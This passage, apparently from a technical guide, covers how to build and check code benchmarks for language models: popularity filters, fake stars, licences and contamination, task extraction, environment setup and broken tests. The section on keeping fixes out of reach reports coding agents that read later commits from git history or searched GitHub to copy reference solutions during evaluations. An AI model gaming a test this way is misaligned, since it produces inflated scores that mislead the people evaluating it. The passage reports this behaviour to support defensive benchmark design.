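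The penalty is too small to keep famous projects out. A project that loses all 10 points for its stars can still score 90. The star component can decide the outcome only for repositories that earn between 50 and 59 points elsewhere. The other components give points for frequent merging, extensive tests and active review, which large, well-known projects tend to have. A builder who wanted to avoid famous projects would need a larger penalty or an upper limit on stars.

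Kumar also took a precaution concerning licences, used pull requests from the six months before the benchmark's contents were fixed, and excluded any whose text was too similar to material from known benchmark repositories. Kumar gave most weight to 43 pull requests in which the problem lies in a file that depends on the changed code, arguing that a model cannot find such a problem by recalling the patch. That is true, but the answers in this benchmark are the reviewers' comments, which were public on the same page, so a model that had memorised them would not need to trace anything between files.

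The six-month window probably reduces contamination more than the star penalty does, but it does not guarantee that a pull request is newer than a given model's training data. Kumar acknowledges that some contamination may remain and recommends that future evaluations use only pull requests merged after each model's cutoff. Kumar compares models by problem type and amount of context but not by project popularity, so the results don't show whether the star penalty reduced contamination.

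### How a star minimum excludes young projects

Stars accumulate over time. If a builder requires at least *T* stars from a repository no more than *a* months old, the repository must have gained an average of at least *T*/*a* stars a month. A minimum of 500 stars works out to about four a month for a ten-year-old project but more than 60 a month for one created eight months ago, a rate that few well-made but ordinary libraries achieve.

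Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) used an extreme popularity filter for *ReCUBE*, a benchmark in which models reconstruct a missing file from the rest of a repository. They required repositories created after January 2025, with a permissive licence, at least 10,000 stars and at least 1,000 forks, and only 20 qualified. A project could have been at most about 14 months old when they published, so it needed to average at least roughly 700 stars a month. The tasks fall into six areas, including frameworks for AI agents, services built on language models, and voice software. Hong and colleagues see this as reflecting current AI engineering, but a benchmark of general programming ability would benefit from more variety.

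Deshpande and colleagues had the same problem when they selected the most-starred new Python projects for RepoClassBench. They excluded repositories that contained keywords such as "LLM" and "GPT", then chose three that did not seem related to language models. *RepoGenReflex* (2024) introduces a completion benchmark that requires repositories to have at least 700 stars, up from 100 in an earlier benchmark, and to have been created in 2023 or later. It takes 200 lines of code from each of eight repositories, so one unusual project supplies an eighth of the tasks.

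Lowering the star minimum is the simplest remedy. The benchmark in *Code2LoRA* (2026) draws most of its 604 repositories from projects with at least 300 stars. To find enough repositories created after 1 April 2025, *Code2LoRA* lowered the minimum to six stars but kept its filters for tests, activity and size, which yielded 92 usable projects. Little seems lost, because running a project's tests checks its usability more directly than any star count.

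Another option is to divide stars by age. A project with 900 stars after six months has gained 150 a month, compared with 25 a month for one with 3,000 stars after ten years. This removes the advantage of older projects but rewards sudden attention, so a project that attracts hundreds of stars in its first week will look exceptional for months. It also doesn't reduce the concentration in fashionable subjects. Among projects of nearly the same age, ranking by stars per month gives almost the same order as ranking by stars.

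Sampling within popularity bands deals with this better. *Source Code Hotspots* (2026), a study of frequently changed code, divides repositories into five bands, from 11–100 stars or forks up to 100,001–1,000,000. A benchmark builder could take the same number of tasks from each band that has enough young projects. Simple random sampling selects mostly repositories near the bottom of the permitted range, because most repositories are there. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) draws 10,000 at random from 116,013 repositories with at least 100 stars, and half of the sample has 211 stars or fewer.

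Bands also let a builder look for the effect that Roberts and colleagues found. If the score gap between popular and less popular projects is much larger for tasks from before the cutoff than for tasks after it, exposure is a likely explanation. A higher score on popular projects isn't enough evidence by itself, since their bug reports may simply be clearer. Including projects with few stars takes more work, because they are probably harder to install and more of them will fail the later checks.

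### Purchased stars and miscounted contributors

Fake stars inflate some repositories' star counts. He et al. found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars in GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. They looked for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

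A repository counted as having run a fake-star campaign only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of its stars overall. In total, 18,617 repositories met these criteria. The problem was worst in July 2024, when campaigns involved 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. Some of the 18,617 may be legitimate projects, but by January 2025, 90% of them had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

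About 84% of these repositories were active for less than ten days, and many had names that suggested pirated software or game cheats. Requiring several months of maintenance and a working test suite would keep nearly all of them out of a benchmark, but those that remain are more of a concern. He and colleagues classified about 580 repositories by hand, and the largest category after spam was AI and language-model projects, at 16.6%, many of them code for academic papers or start-up products. A high star minimum tends to select the same kinds of young project.

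Sellers often offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so one purchase could lift a repository above the minimum in *SWE-Bench++*, though it would still have to pass the other filters. A builder can look for a sudden jump in a project's star history, or check whether other software uses it. Of the published packages that He and colleagues linked to suspected campaigns, 70% had no other package depending on them. Purchased stars also make star counts a worse guide to exposure, because they don't themselves put code into more corpora. A penalty like Kumar's would then fall on projects that few people had copied.

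Contributor counts can be too high or too low. Because GitHub counts usernames, one developer with a personal and a work account can appear as two people. Bots, such as those that update dependencies, also count as contributors, so requiring at least two contributors doesn't guarantee two humans. Conversely, a team appears as one contributor if it commits through a shared account or if one person uploaded its project to GitHub without the earlier history. Bots also distort activity filters, because their automatic updates can make an abandoned project look maintained.

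Kumar's check for AI reviewers could partly solve this problem. It flags known AI review accounts and usernames that end in "[bot]" or contain "-bot", and drops a pull request if more than 30% of its review comments appear to come from AI. The same name check could remove bots from a contributor count, although it would miss a bot with an ordinary name. If the aim is to find code that someone other than the author has reviewed, Kumar's count of substantive human comments on recent pull requests is more direct evidence than the number of contributors.

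## Licences: permission to publish and likelihood of training use

A project's licence sets the terms for republishing its code, and a project that passes every date and quality filter is still unusable if those terms don't let the benchmark builder republish it. Users of a benchmark need the project files as well as the tasks, and builders often supply both in a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Some builders also use the licence to help judge whether models have trained on the code, since several training corpora exclude code under certain licences.

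A permissive licence lets almost anyone republish the code, which makes it attractive to builders of both benchmarks and training corpora. A copyleft licence may keep code out of some corpora, but it attaches conditions to the published benchmark.

### What each type of licence allows

Popescu's Delft University of Technology thesis, *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (2025), divides the common open-source licences into permissive licences and three kinds of copyleft.

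| Type | Examples | Main condition for redistributing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD, Apache-2.0 | Keep the copyright notice |
| Weak copyleft | LGPL, MPL | Share changes to the original code under the same licence |
| Strong copyleft | GPL | Share the whole derived program under the same licence |
| Network copyleft | AGPL | As for the GPL, and also when others use the program over a network |

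Copyleft licences allow publication. A builder can include a GPL project in a benchmark by keeping its licence and supplying the source code, which a code benchmark does anyway. Any project files the builder modifies must also stay under the GPL.

A public repository with no licence is a worse choice. Ordinary copyright applies, so the benchmark builder needs the owner's permission to republish the code. A missing licence doesn't keep code out of training data either, since The Stack v2 includes unlicensed files as well as permissively licensed ones.

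### The Heap: copyleft code compared with open corpora

Many corpus builders leave out copyleft code because they worry about the legal status of their models' output. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Heap* that such code is unattractive for training because users of the resulting model might have to publish their own code. For both reasons, they chose copyleft code for a dataset that tests models on unseen code.

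The Heap covers 57 programming languages. For each language, the researchers collected up to 50,000 copyleft repositories created between January 2008 and August 2024, starting with the most starred. They obtained 733,663 repositories containing about 97 million files. Removing exact copies within the collection left 32.7 million files.

They did not rely on the licence alone. They compared the files with five public code datasets, including both versions of The Stack and RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model. Before comparing, they stripped out comments and spacing, so that a deleted licence notice could not hide a copy. They found exact copies by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. For near-duplicates, they cut each file into overlapping pieces of seven characters and measured how many pieces two files had in common. If *A*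 and *B* are the sets of pieces, the similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

and a value above 0.7 counts as a near-duplicate. Two files with 1,000 distinct pieces each, 850 of them shared, have a similarity of 850/1,150, or 0.74, and so count as near-duplicates. With 800 shared pieces the value is 0.67, and they do not. In practice the researchers estimated these values from short signatures, with settings that catch more copies at the cost of some false matches.

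The Heap keeps the matching files and marks them, so users have to filter them out. The paper's sample record, for example, is a GPL-2.0 Lisp file with an exact copy in The Stack v2.

The comparison leaves out two other corpora, The Pile and CodeClippy, because the language labels it needed were missing or wrong. It also matches only whole files, so a single function copied into a different file could be missed. The Heap has no date rule, and much of its code is older than any current model. A company that gathered its own code from GitHub without a licence filter could have trained on all of it. Adding a date rule would help, but it would further reduce the supply in languages that already have little copyleft code. The Heap has only 130 repositories for SQL and 35 for NewLisp.

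### SWE-Bench Pro: copyleft and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, applied the licence argument to tasks that ask a model to fix bugs or add features. Their benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 copyleft projects, released in full.
- **Held-out:** 858 tasks from 12 other copyleft projects, kept private so that Scale AI can later check for overfitting to the public set.
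- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from start-ups. Scale AI publishes the scores but cannot release the code for legal reasons.

Deng and colleagues name two measures against contamination, using copyleft-licensed code and using private code. They don't name a date rule. They consider the public code unlikely to be in commercial training sets because its licences create legal barriers. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement makes the stronger claim that models haven't been trained on this code. Kumar over-sampled GPL projects for SWE-PRBench because of the same legal barriers.

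The scores on the public and commercial sets are the closest thing to a test of this design. The 2025 figures below come from Deng and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from Scale AI's leaderboards, as copied in September by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. Scale AI ran the 2026 models with different agent software (the program that lets a model read files and run commands), so only figures within the same row are comparable.

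| Model | Year | Public set | Commercial set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
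| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The 2025 public scores come from runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues don't state the cost limit for the commercial runs, but Scale Labs makes the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.1 on its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page. The budget has a large effect on scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks in another set of runs. Morph's table places that figure beside the 9.1%, which makes the gap look about four times as large.

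Every model did worse on the commercial set, although with only 276 tasks, differences of about five points could be due to chance. Scale Labs presents the drop as a sign that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of working in company codebases. The results fit both explanations, because the two sets contain different projects and probably differ in difficulty, as well as in whether the code was public. Faulty tasks could also affect the gap, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

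None of these figures isolates the effect of the licence. Doing so would require testing the same models on permissive and copyleft tasks of similar age and difficulty. Comparing SWE-Bench Pro with SWE-bench Verified doesn't work, because 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines, whereas the average Pro solution changes 107 lines across four files.

Comparing the public and held-out sets would be cleaner, since both use copyleft projects. If a new model improved much more on the public tasks, exposure to the released benchmark would be a likely cause. However, Scale Labs does not plan to publish held-out scores on its public leaderboards. The held-out set is also only partly hidden. Its projects are on GitHub, so a company could have trained on their code without knowing which changes had become tasks.

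The milder cases of contamination in OpenAI's February 2026 audit showed that the licences had not kept all of this material out of training either.

### Copyleft code in corpora that filter by licence

Popescu measured how much GPL and AGPL code was in six public training datasets, which together held 514 million code files. He first collected about 35 million files, in 32 languages, from repositories under these licences and looked for exact copies in the datasets. He then searched the opening comment of each dataset file for the licences' names.

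| Dataset | Permissive code only? | Exact copies of strong-copyleft files | Files with a copyleft notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | Yes | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.24% | 3.97% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| The Pile | No | 22.80% | 4.56% |

The two filtered datasets contain far fewer files with a copyleft notice, so their filters had some effect. But about one in 18 of their files still matched a file from a copyleft project, a slightly higher rate than in GitHub-Code, which had no filter. Popescu treats these rates as a minimum because he counted only exact copies of the files he had collected.

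A match does not prove a licence violation, since a GPL project may have legitimately copied a file from an MIT one. The direction of copying does not matter to a benchmark builder, because the model could have trained on the file either way.

For a benchmark builder, the share of a copyleft collection already in a corpus is more useful than these percentages, which describe the corpora. Popescu's second dataset, StackLessV2, provides that share for Java. It began with 7.80 million files from about 10,000 GPL and AGPL repositories created up to April 2024. Removing automatically generated files and internal copies left about 3.03 million. Of these, roughly 0.90 million had an exact copy in the Java part of The Stack v2, and another 0.80 million had a near-duplicate there. The remaining 1.33 million, or 44%, had neither.

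More than half of the distinct files from these copyleft projects had a copy or close match in a corpus meant to exclude their licences. Some of the near-duplicates are probably false matches, since Java files often share standard passages, and a close match may be an older version that lacks a particular fix. But exact copies alone make up 30%, which is too many for a benchmark builder to rely on the licence.

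Copying between projects explains much of this. If a developer copies a GPL file into an MIT-licensed repository, a corpus builder who checks only the repository's licence will accept the file. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) found that misidentified origins had let non-permissive code into The Stack v2 in this way. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) calls licences "a weak pre-filter". To find unseen files for a contest in detecting training data, Katzy and colleagues used The Heap's near-duplicate marks as well as its licence selection.

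### Models with undisclosed training data

Benchmark builders can search an open training corpus for copies of a repository, but if the corpus is undisclosed, they usually don't even know which licences it excluded. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of models' confidence when completing code, tested 18 models on projects under the GPL and related licences. The researchers chose these projects because LLaMA's developers had kept only Apache, BSD and MIT projects. StarCoder2 was the only other model with a documented licence filter, so the researchers could not confirm whether the remaining 16 had GPL code in their training data. Even LLaMA may have been trained on copyleft code, because RedPajama used the same three licences and still contained copies of copyleft files.

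The deterrent also depends on how a company interprets the law. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, called training on copyleft code a legal and ethical dilemma. A company has less reason to filter it out if it considers training fair use, an exception to copyright in US law. Popescu notes that OpenAI made this argument when The New York Times sued it over the use of the newspaper's articles. The same argument would cover a GPL repository, though the case isn't about code and doesn't show what OpenAI trains on.

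### Checking and recording licences

GitHub reports one main licence per repository, which is enough for a first search. The builder should also read the opening comments of the files that a task uses, since a project under an MIT licence can contain files with other terms. Popescu searched the opening comments in six datasets for licence names and for phrases such as "confidential" and "please do not share". In five of the datasets, between 5% and 7.5% of these comments contained an ownership or copyright disclaimer. One file in RedPajama prohibited reproduction without a company's consent.

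A file without a copyleft notice may still be under a copyleft licence. RedPajama had about 100 times as many exact copies of copyleft files as files with a copyleft notice. For important files, a benchmark builder can trace the origin as Jahanshahi and Mockus did. They computed each file's hash, looked it up in World of Code, an index of the history of nearly all public repositories, and found the earliest commit that contained the same file. They then compared the licence of that first repository with the one recorded in the corpus. This lookup also reveals old files copied into a new project. It only matches identical files, so it misses a copy that differs by even one character.

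Projects sometimes change their licences. Suppose a project used the MIT licence until March 2024 and the AGPL afterwards. A builder who takes a snapshot from 2025 must follow the AGPL, while the older versions normally remain available under MIT. At best, the change keeps only new code out of training data, because a corpus collected in 2023 could already contain the code written by then. The builder should therefore record the licence in the snapshot itself and the date of the check. The Heap stores a licence and a collection date for every file.

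If a project has no licence, the builder can ask the owner to add one or to give written permission. If the owner does neither, it is safer to leave the project out of any benchmark that republishes code.

### Publishing pointers and scripts

A builder who can't redistribute a project can still publish instructions for obtaining it. Each task needs the repository's address, the identifier of the commit before the fix, and a script that downloads that commit and installs the project. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so users can confirm that they have the right version. SWE-PRBench records the identifiers of the commits before and after each change, but it also includes the changes.

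The reference patch and the developers' tests are also project code, so a benchmark that avoids redistribution should point to them rather than include copies. It should also share Dockerfiles instead of built images, since a built image contains the project and a Dockerfile need not.

Pointers stop working if an owner deletes a repository or makes it private. The builder should keep a private copy where the law allows it, and check the links before each round of testing. Anyone who follows a pointer can also find the fix, so pointers don't hide the answers.

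### A rule for choosing

A builder who must publish the code should accept only projects whose licences allow it, and rely on the date rule to avoid contamination. Projects with permissive licences are the simplest choice. Copyleft projects are worth adding if the builder can meet their terms, since they widen the pool and some training corpora may have left them out. A fix from before a model's training cutoff is ineligible whatever its licence.

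A builder who doesn't need to publish the benchmark should first look for private code and get the owner's permission to test models on it. Testing a commercial model sends the code to the company that runs the model, so the builder also needs that company's agreement not to keep the code or train on it. If no private code is available, the next best source is recent public projects, and the builder should keep the chosen tasks unpublished. A copyleft project is slightly preferable to an equally recent permissive one, but a newer permissive project is better than an older copyleft one.

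## Running the selection and turning projects into tasks

After setting the rules for date, quality and licence, a benchmark builder searches for repositories and filters them by those rules. To turn a repository's history into tasks, the builder extracts issues with their fixes, rebuilds the project as it was before each fix, runs the tests and records the choices made. Most candidates drop out during this process, and some kinds of project drop out more than others, which affects what the benchmark measures.

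### Searching for repositories

GitHub's search interface is the usual starting point. It can filter by language, stars and creation date, and its results are current. But it returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the builder has to split a larger search, for example by month of creation. GitHub also limits how often a program can send requests.

GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, avoids both limits. It publishes a file of each day's public events, such as new issues and merged pull requests. Each event is dated, which suits a builder who dates individual tasks. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) took issue texts, discussions and pull request records from GH Archive. They then downloaded the repositories with their full histories so that they could examine the commits without sending more requests to GitHub.

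A third source is BigQuery, Google's paid service for searching large databases, which hosts a copy of about 2.8 million open-source repositories. It is most useful when the builder needs to know which files a project contains. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) used it to build *FORMULACODE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can make scientific Python software run faster. They needed projects whose developers already measured speed, so they searched for files such as `asv.conf.json`, which configures a popular tool for measuring it. They also excluded forks and required support for Python 3.8 or later, merged pull requests, and active maintenance in the previous three years.

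The search found 766 repositories in about 48 seconds and cost $9.40. GitHub's search interface yielded the same number, but more slowly. Either way, searching is a small part of the cost. Sehgal and colleagues spent another $446 on a commercial language model to help install the projects. A full run took about 32 hours on a large server and needed about 2 terabytes of disk space for the Docker images.

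BigQuery's copy covers only a small part of GitHub, and a builder who wants projects created in the last few months should check that it is recent enough.

The first filter should remove forks, mirrors and archived projects, which GitHub labels. Repositories that collect links, tutorials, course exercises or interview answers are harder to find automatically, and many have tens of thousands of stars. Most of these fail a later requirement for tests and merged bug fixes, but a benchmark builder who takes functions from files instead of using pull requests should check the project list by hand.

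### SWE-bench-Live: 8,577 repositories, 93 in the benchmark

SWE-bench-Live uses the same kind of task as SWE-bench but takes recent issues from many more projects. Zhang, He and colleagues began with a GitHub search in April 2025 (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025).

| Step | Requirements | Repositories left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Python as main language, over 1,000 stars | 8,577 | |
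| Activity and language | Over 200 issues and pull requests, over 200 forks, at least 60% of the code in Python | 3,316 | 39% |
| Licence | A valid open-source licence | 2,609 | 79% |
| Usable tasks | At least one task that passed the checks below | 93 | 3.6% |

From the 2,609 repositories, the team took issues created between 1 January 2024 and 20 April 2025 and applied the same checks as SWE-bench. They built a separate environment for each issue, ran the tests repeatedly and kept only tasks that gave the same results every time. This left 1,319 tasks.

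Only 1.1% of the original repositories supplied any tasks. The published figures drop from 2,609 repositories to 93 in one step, so it is unclear how many projects had no suitable issue and how many had one but could not be installed. This matters because installation problems remove certain kinds of project more than others.

The tasks are also concentrated in a few projects. The three largest are Conan, a package manager for C and C++ (136 tasks); cfn-lint, which checks configuration files for Amazon's cloud (102); and Matplotlib (85). Together they supply 24% of the tasks, and the ten largest projects supply half. The median project supplies six, and 17 projects supply only one each. The tasks are still less concentrated than in SWE-bench, where Django alone accounts for 37%.

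A builder can reduce the concentration by capping the number of tasks per project. If SWE-bench-Live had taken no more than 30 tasks from any project, it would have kept 949 tasks, and the three largest projects would have supplied 9% of them. A builder can instead keep every task, calculate the resolved rate for each project, and average those rates. Averaging gives a project with one task as much weight as Conan, so this method probably needs a minimum number of tasks per project.

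### SWE-rebench: 450,000 pull requests, 294 benchmark tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius started from pull requests instead of a list of popular projects. Their published rules don't require a minimum number of stars.

| Step | Left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 | |
| Candidate tasks | about 153,400 | 34% |
| Tasks that install and pass the checks | 21,336 | 14% |
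| Benchmark tasks | 294 | 1.4% |

The 450,000 pull requests came from more than 30,000 repositories with permissive licences, in which Python made up over 75% of the lines of code. The linked issues all dated from before 1 May 2025. To become a candidate, a pull request had to meet these conditions:

- The maintainers had merged it into the main branch and marked the issue as resolved.
- It was linked to only one issue, with a description longer than 10 characters.
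- It added or changed tests and also changed other code.
- It changed between 1 and 15 files.

Installation and testing removed 86% of the candidates, more than any earlier step. The remaining 21,336 tasks came from 3,468 repositories, about 37 times as many repositories as in SWE-bench-Live.

Most of these tasks were meant for training models. For the benchmark, the team kept only issues created in 2025, written in English and between 16 and 1,000 words long. Each reference patch could change at most three files and contain at most 500 words, and each task could have at most 50 fail-to-pass tests. The team also kept a task only if a language model rated its difficulty as low to moderate, and if running the tests before the fix did not produce certain errors that suggest a missing name. This left 294 tasks from 169 repositories, or roughly one task for every 1,500 of the initial pull requests.

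The date rule accounts for an unknown part of the last reduction. Several of the other limits favour small, easy fixes, so the benchmark provides little evidence about changes that span many files. The 294 tasks are also in the same public release as the training tasks, so companies that train on that release could easily include the benchmark by accident. Publishing the two separately and taking them from different projects would be safer.

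### Extracting the fix

A task starts from the base commit, the version of the project before the fix. Software compares the base commit with a later one and splits the differences into the new tests (changes to test files) and the reference patch (all other changes).

Ending the comparison at the wrong commit can spoil a task. SWE-bench compared the base commit with the commit that merged the pull request. If other developers had merged work in the meantime, the difference could include it, and the tests might then check features unrelated to the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues compared the base commit with the last commit on the developer's own branch if that branch still existed. Otherwise, they used the merge commit and recorded this in the task's data.

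The tests also need to run more than once, because some pass or fail at random. Suppose a test fails half the time whatever the code does. In one run before the fix and one after, it has a 25% chance of failing first and passing second, which makes it look like a valid fail-to-pass test. If the builder runs it three times before the fix and three times after, and requires it to fail every time before and pass every time after, the chance falls to about 1.6%.

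In FormulaCode's tasks, a good patch makes the software faster. Sehgal and colleagues measured each program repeatedly and kept a task only if the developers' own patch gave a statistically significant speedup. Of the 1,232 tasks they could install, 957 met this condition.

### Which projects survive automated setup

Installing an unfamiliar project can take a person hours, so language models now do it for large benchmarks. Badertdinov and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each project's installation files and asked for up to three sets of instructions. If a set failed, the model tried to correct it using the error messages. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

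The method can fail even when a project works. The team tried it on 18 SWE-bench tasks, each from a different project that people had already installed by hand. It succeeded on 8 tasks with three attempts per task, and on 9 with ten. Some attempts failed because the software that reads test results could not interpret the output of projects with their own test systems, such as Django.

Automated setup therefore favours projects with clear installation files and common testing tools, and probably those written entirely in Python. Sehgal and colleagues note that many scientific packages contain C or Fortran code that must be compiled, and that their build steps change over the years. They obtained working environments for 39% of their 3,181 candidates, although they stopped early to save money and expected to reach more. Software that needs a graphics card, a database server or a paid account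 is likely to drop out too.

A coding model should also find these projects easier to work on, since it has to run the tests itself. Scores on the surviving tasks may therefore overstate how well a model would do on an ordinary repository.

The setup model may also bias the selection toward code that models have already seen, because it may be better at identifying the packages a project needs if it was trained on that project. A builder could check for this by comparing installation success rates for repositories created before and after the setup model's training cutoff, among projects of similar size and popularity.

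Several methods recover some of the lost projects. Sehgal and colleagues first tried installation scripts that had worked for the same project, starting with the one closest in date. Zhang and colleagues used an agent that could type commands, read the results and search the web for help. On the 18-task trial, a comparable agent installed 8 projects in a single attempt, compared with 6 for the simpler method, but the agent used far more computing. If a builder has time for some manual work, it is best used on the kinds of project that fail most often.

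### Installing packages from the right date

A Python project usually depends on other packages, often without specifying exact versions. The standard installer, pip, then chooses the newest ones. For a task from March 2024, pip could install a package released in 2026 that no longer works with the project's code. The project may fail to install, or its tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

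Zhang and colleagues solved this with a proxy they call a "time-machine". It sits between pip and the package index and offers only versions released no later than the base commit, so pip picks the newest version that existed at the time.

Badertdinov and colleagues instead recorded the exact version of every package after the first successful installation and reused that list later. This keeps a working environment stable, but it doesn't help with an old project that cannot be installed. They also grouped tasks by the project's version number and built one environment per group, based on the group's latest commit. This saves work, but an earlier commit in the group may have needed different packages.

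The two methods work well together. The builder can use the proxy for the first installation and the recorded list for every later one. Neither method covers system libraries, which a project may need but pip doesn't install, so the builder should also save the finished Docker image where the licences allow it.

A project from last month normally works with this month's packages, but incompatibilities become more likely as the benchmark ages. Anyone who rebuilds the environments two years later will need the dates.

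### Keeping the fix out of reach during the test

A modern coding agent may find a task's answer during the test, even if the task is newer than the model's training data. Every task of this kind comes from a fix that developers have already published, and the agent can run commands to search for it.

An agent may find the developers' fix in the project's own Git history. When a builder resets a repository to the base commit, the visible files return to their earlier state, but Git keeps the later commits in a hidden folder. Other branches and tags may still lead to those commits, and `git log --all` lists every commit they reach. The agent can then display the fix and copy it.

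In 2025, after reports that agents had read future commits in SWE-bench, its maintainers confirmed that their code for removing later history had left some of it in place. They fixed the fault and said that it seemed to affect only more recent models. Such a flaw can go unnoticed for years because older models don't search the commit history.

The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

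An agent with internet access can also look up the solution, because the issue, the pull request and the corrected file are all on GitHub, and the task description is usually detailed enough to find them. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, published a work log in which an agent used GitHub's command-line tool to search for the original pull request. Using newer tasks does not reduce this risk, because even a fix merged yesterday is already online.

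Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reran SWE-bench Pro with access to the repository history and the internet blocked. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may have come from losing documentation that a developer would normally consult, rather than from losing fixes to copy. Cursor also has some interest in showing the weaknesses of public benchmarks, because it has its own benchmark made from non-public code. But drops of 14 and 21 points are large enough to make scores hard to interpret when agents have that access.

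Cursor replaced the entire commit history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. Superconductor kept the commits up to the base commit and removed the rest, along with the branches, tags and temporary records that could lead to them. Superconductor's approach seems better for most benchmarks because developers often read old commits to learn why code looks as it does, and those commits don't normally contain the fix.

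A builder can test the result by looking up the commit that fixed the bug by its identifier in Git, which should produce an error. A copy of that commit would have a different identifier, so it is also worth listing all remaining commits and checking that none is newer than the base commit.

Blocking all internet access can stop an agent from installing packages, so Cursor allowed connections only to a list of package registries. It described this as a best-effort measure. If the project under test is itself a published package, the registry may offer a later release that contains the fix. An agent working on a Django bug, for example, could download the next version of Django and compare the files. The dated proxy that Zhang and colleagues used for installation would prevent this if the builder kept it running during the test. Otherwise, the builder should install everything in advance and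 allow no connections.

### Recent tasks can still have faulty tests

Choosing recent code does nothing to make the tests fair. Tasks from 2026 can just as easily have faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI found many such faults in July 2026, when it audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models. Agents with access to the project then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

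The audit found the strict tests and missing requirements already known from SWE-bench Verified, along with misleading descriptions and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The reviewers agreed less on the type of fault than on whether a task had one. Engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-based review did so in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the first filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

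The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. The lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have matched an unstated detail by chance or reproduced it from its training data.

#### Requirements that the description omits

Two studies from late 2026 examined tests that require something the task never mentions. *SpecGuard* (October 2026) covered 349 SWE-bench tasks, each with a disputed check. In 72% of them, the check tested behaviour that the issue described. In 13% it tested closely related behaviour that the issue didn't state, and in 15% nothing in the issue determined the right answer. These shares apply only to the disputed tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

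*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) has better figures for whole benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the reference patch. The models judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, on a scale from 1 (the tests check what the description says) to 4 (the tests check how the developers wrote their fix). Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified, meaning its tests were too strict, only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

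On tasks that human reviewers had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly marked 4% of the sound ones. They then marked 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks as overspecified. In one Django task, the issue describes a date field that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test accepts only the text "0-0-0" as the result, which does not appear in the issue. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes another Django task in which the test requires the exact wording of a warning.

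The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the marked tasks and 88% of the others. The marked tasks could be harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove that the tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then used the loosened versions to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. For comparison, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had marked, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the 61% therefore probably passed because the tests had become too lenient, but the difference between the two figures suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct.

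#### Checks that a builder can run

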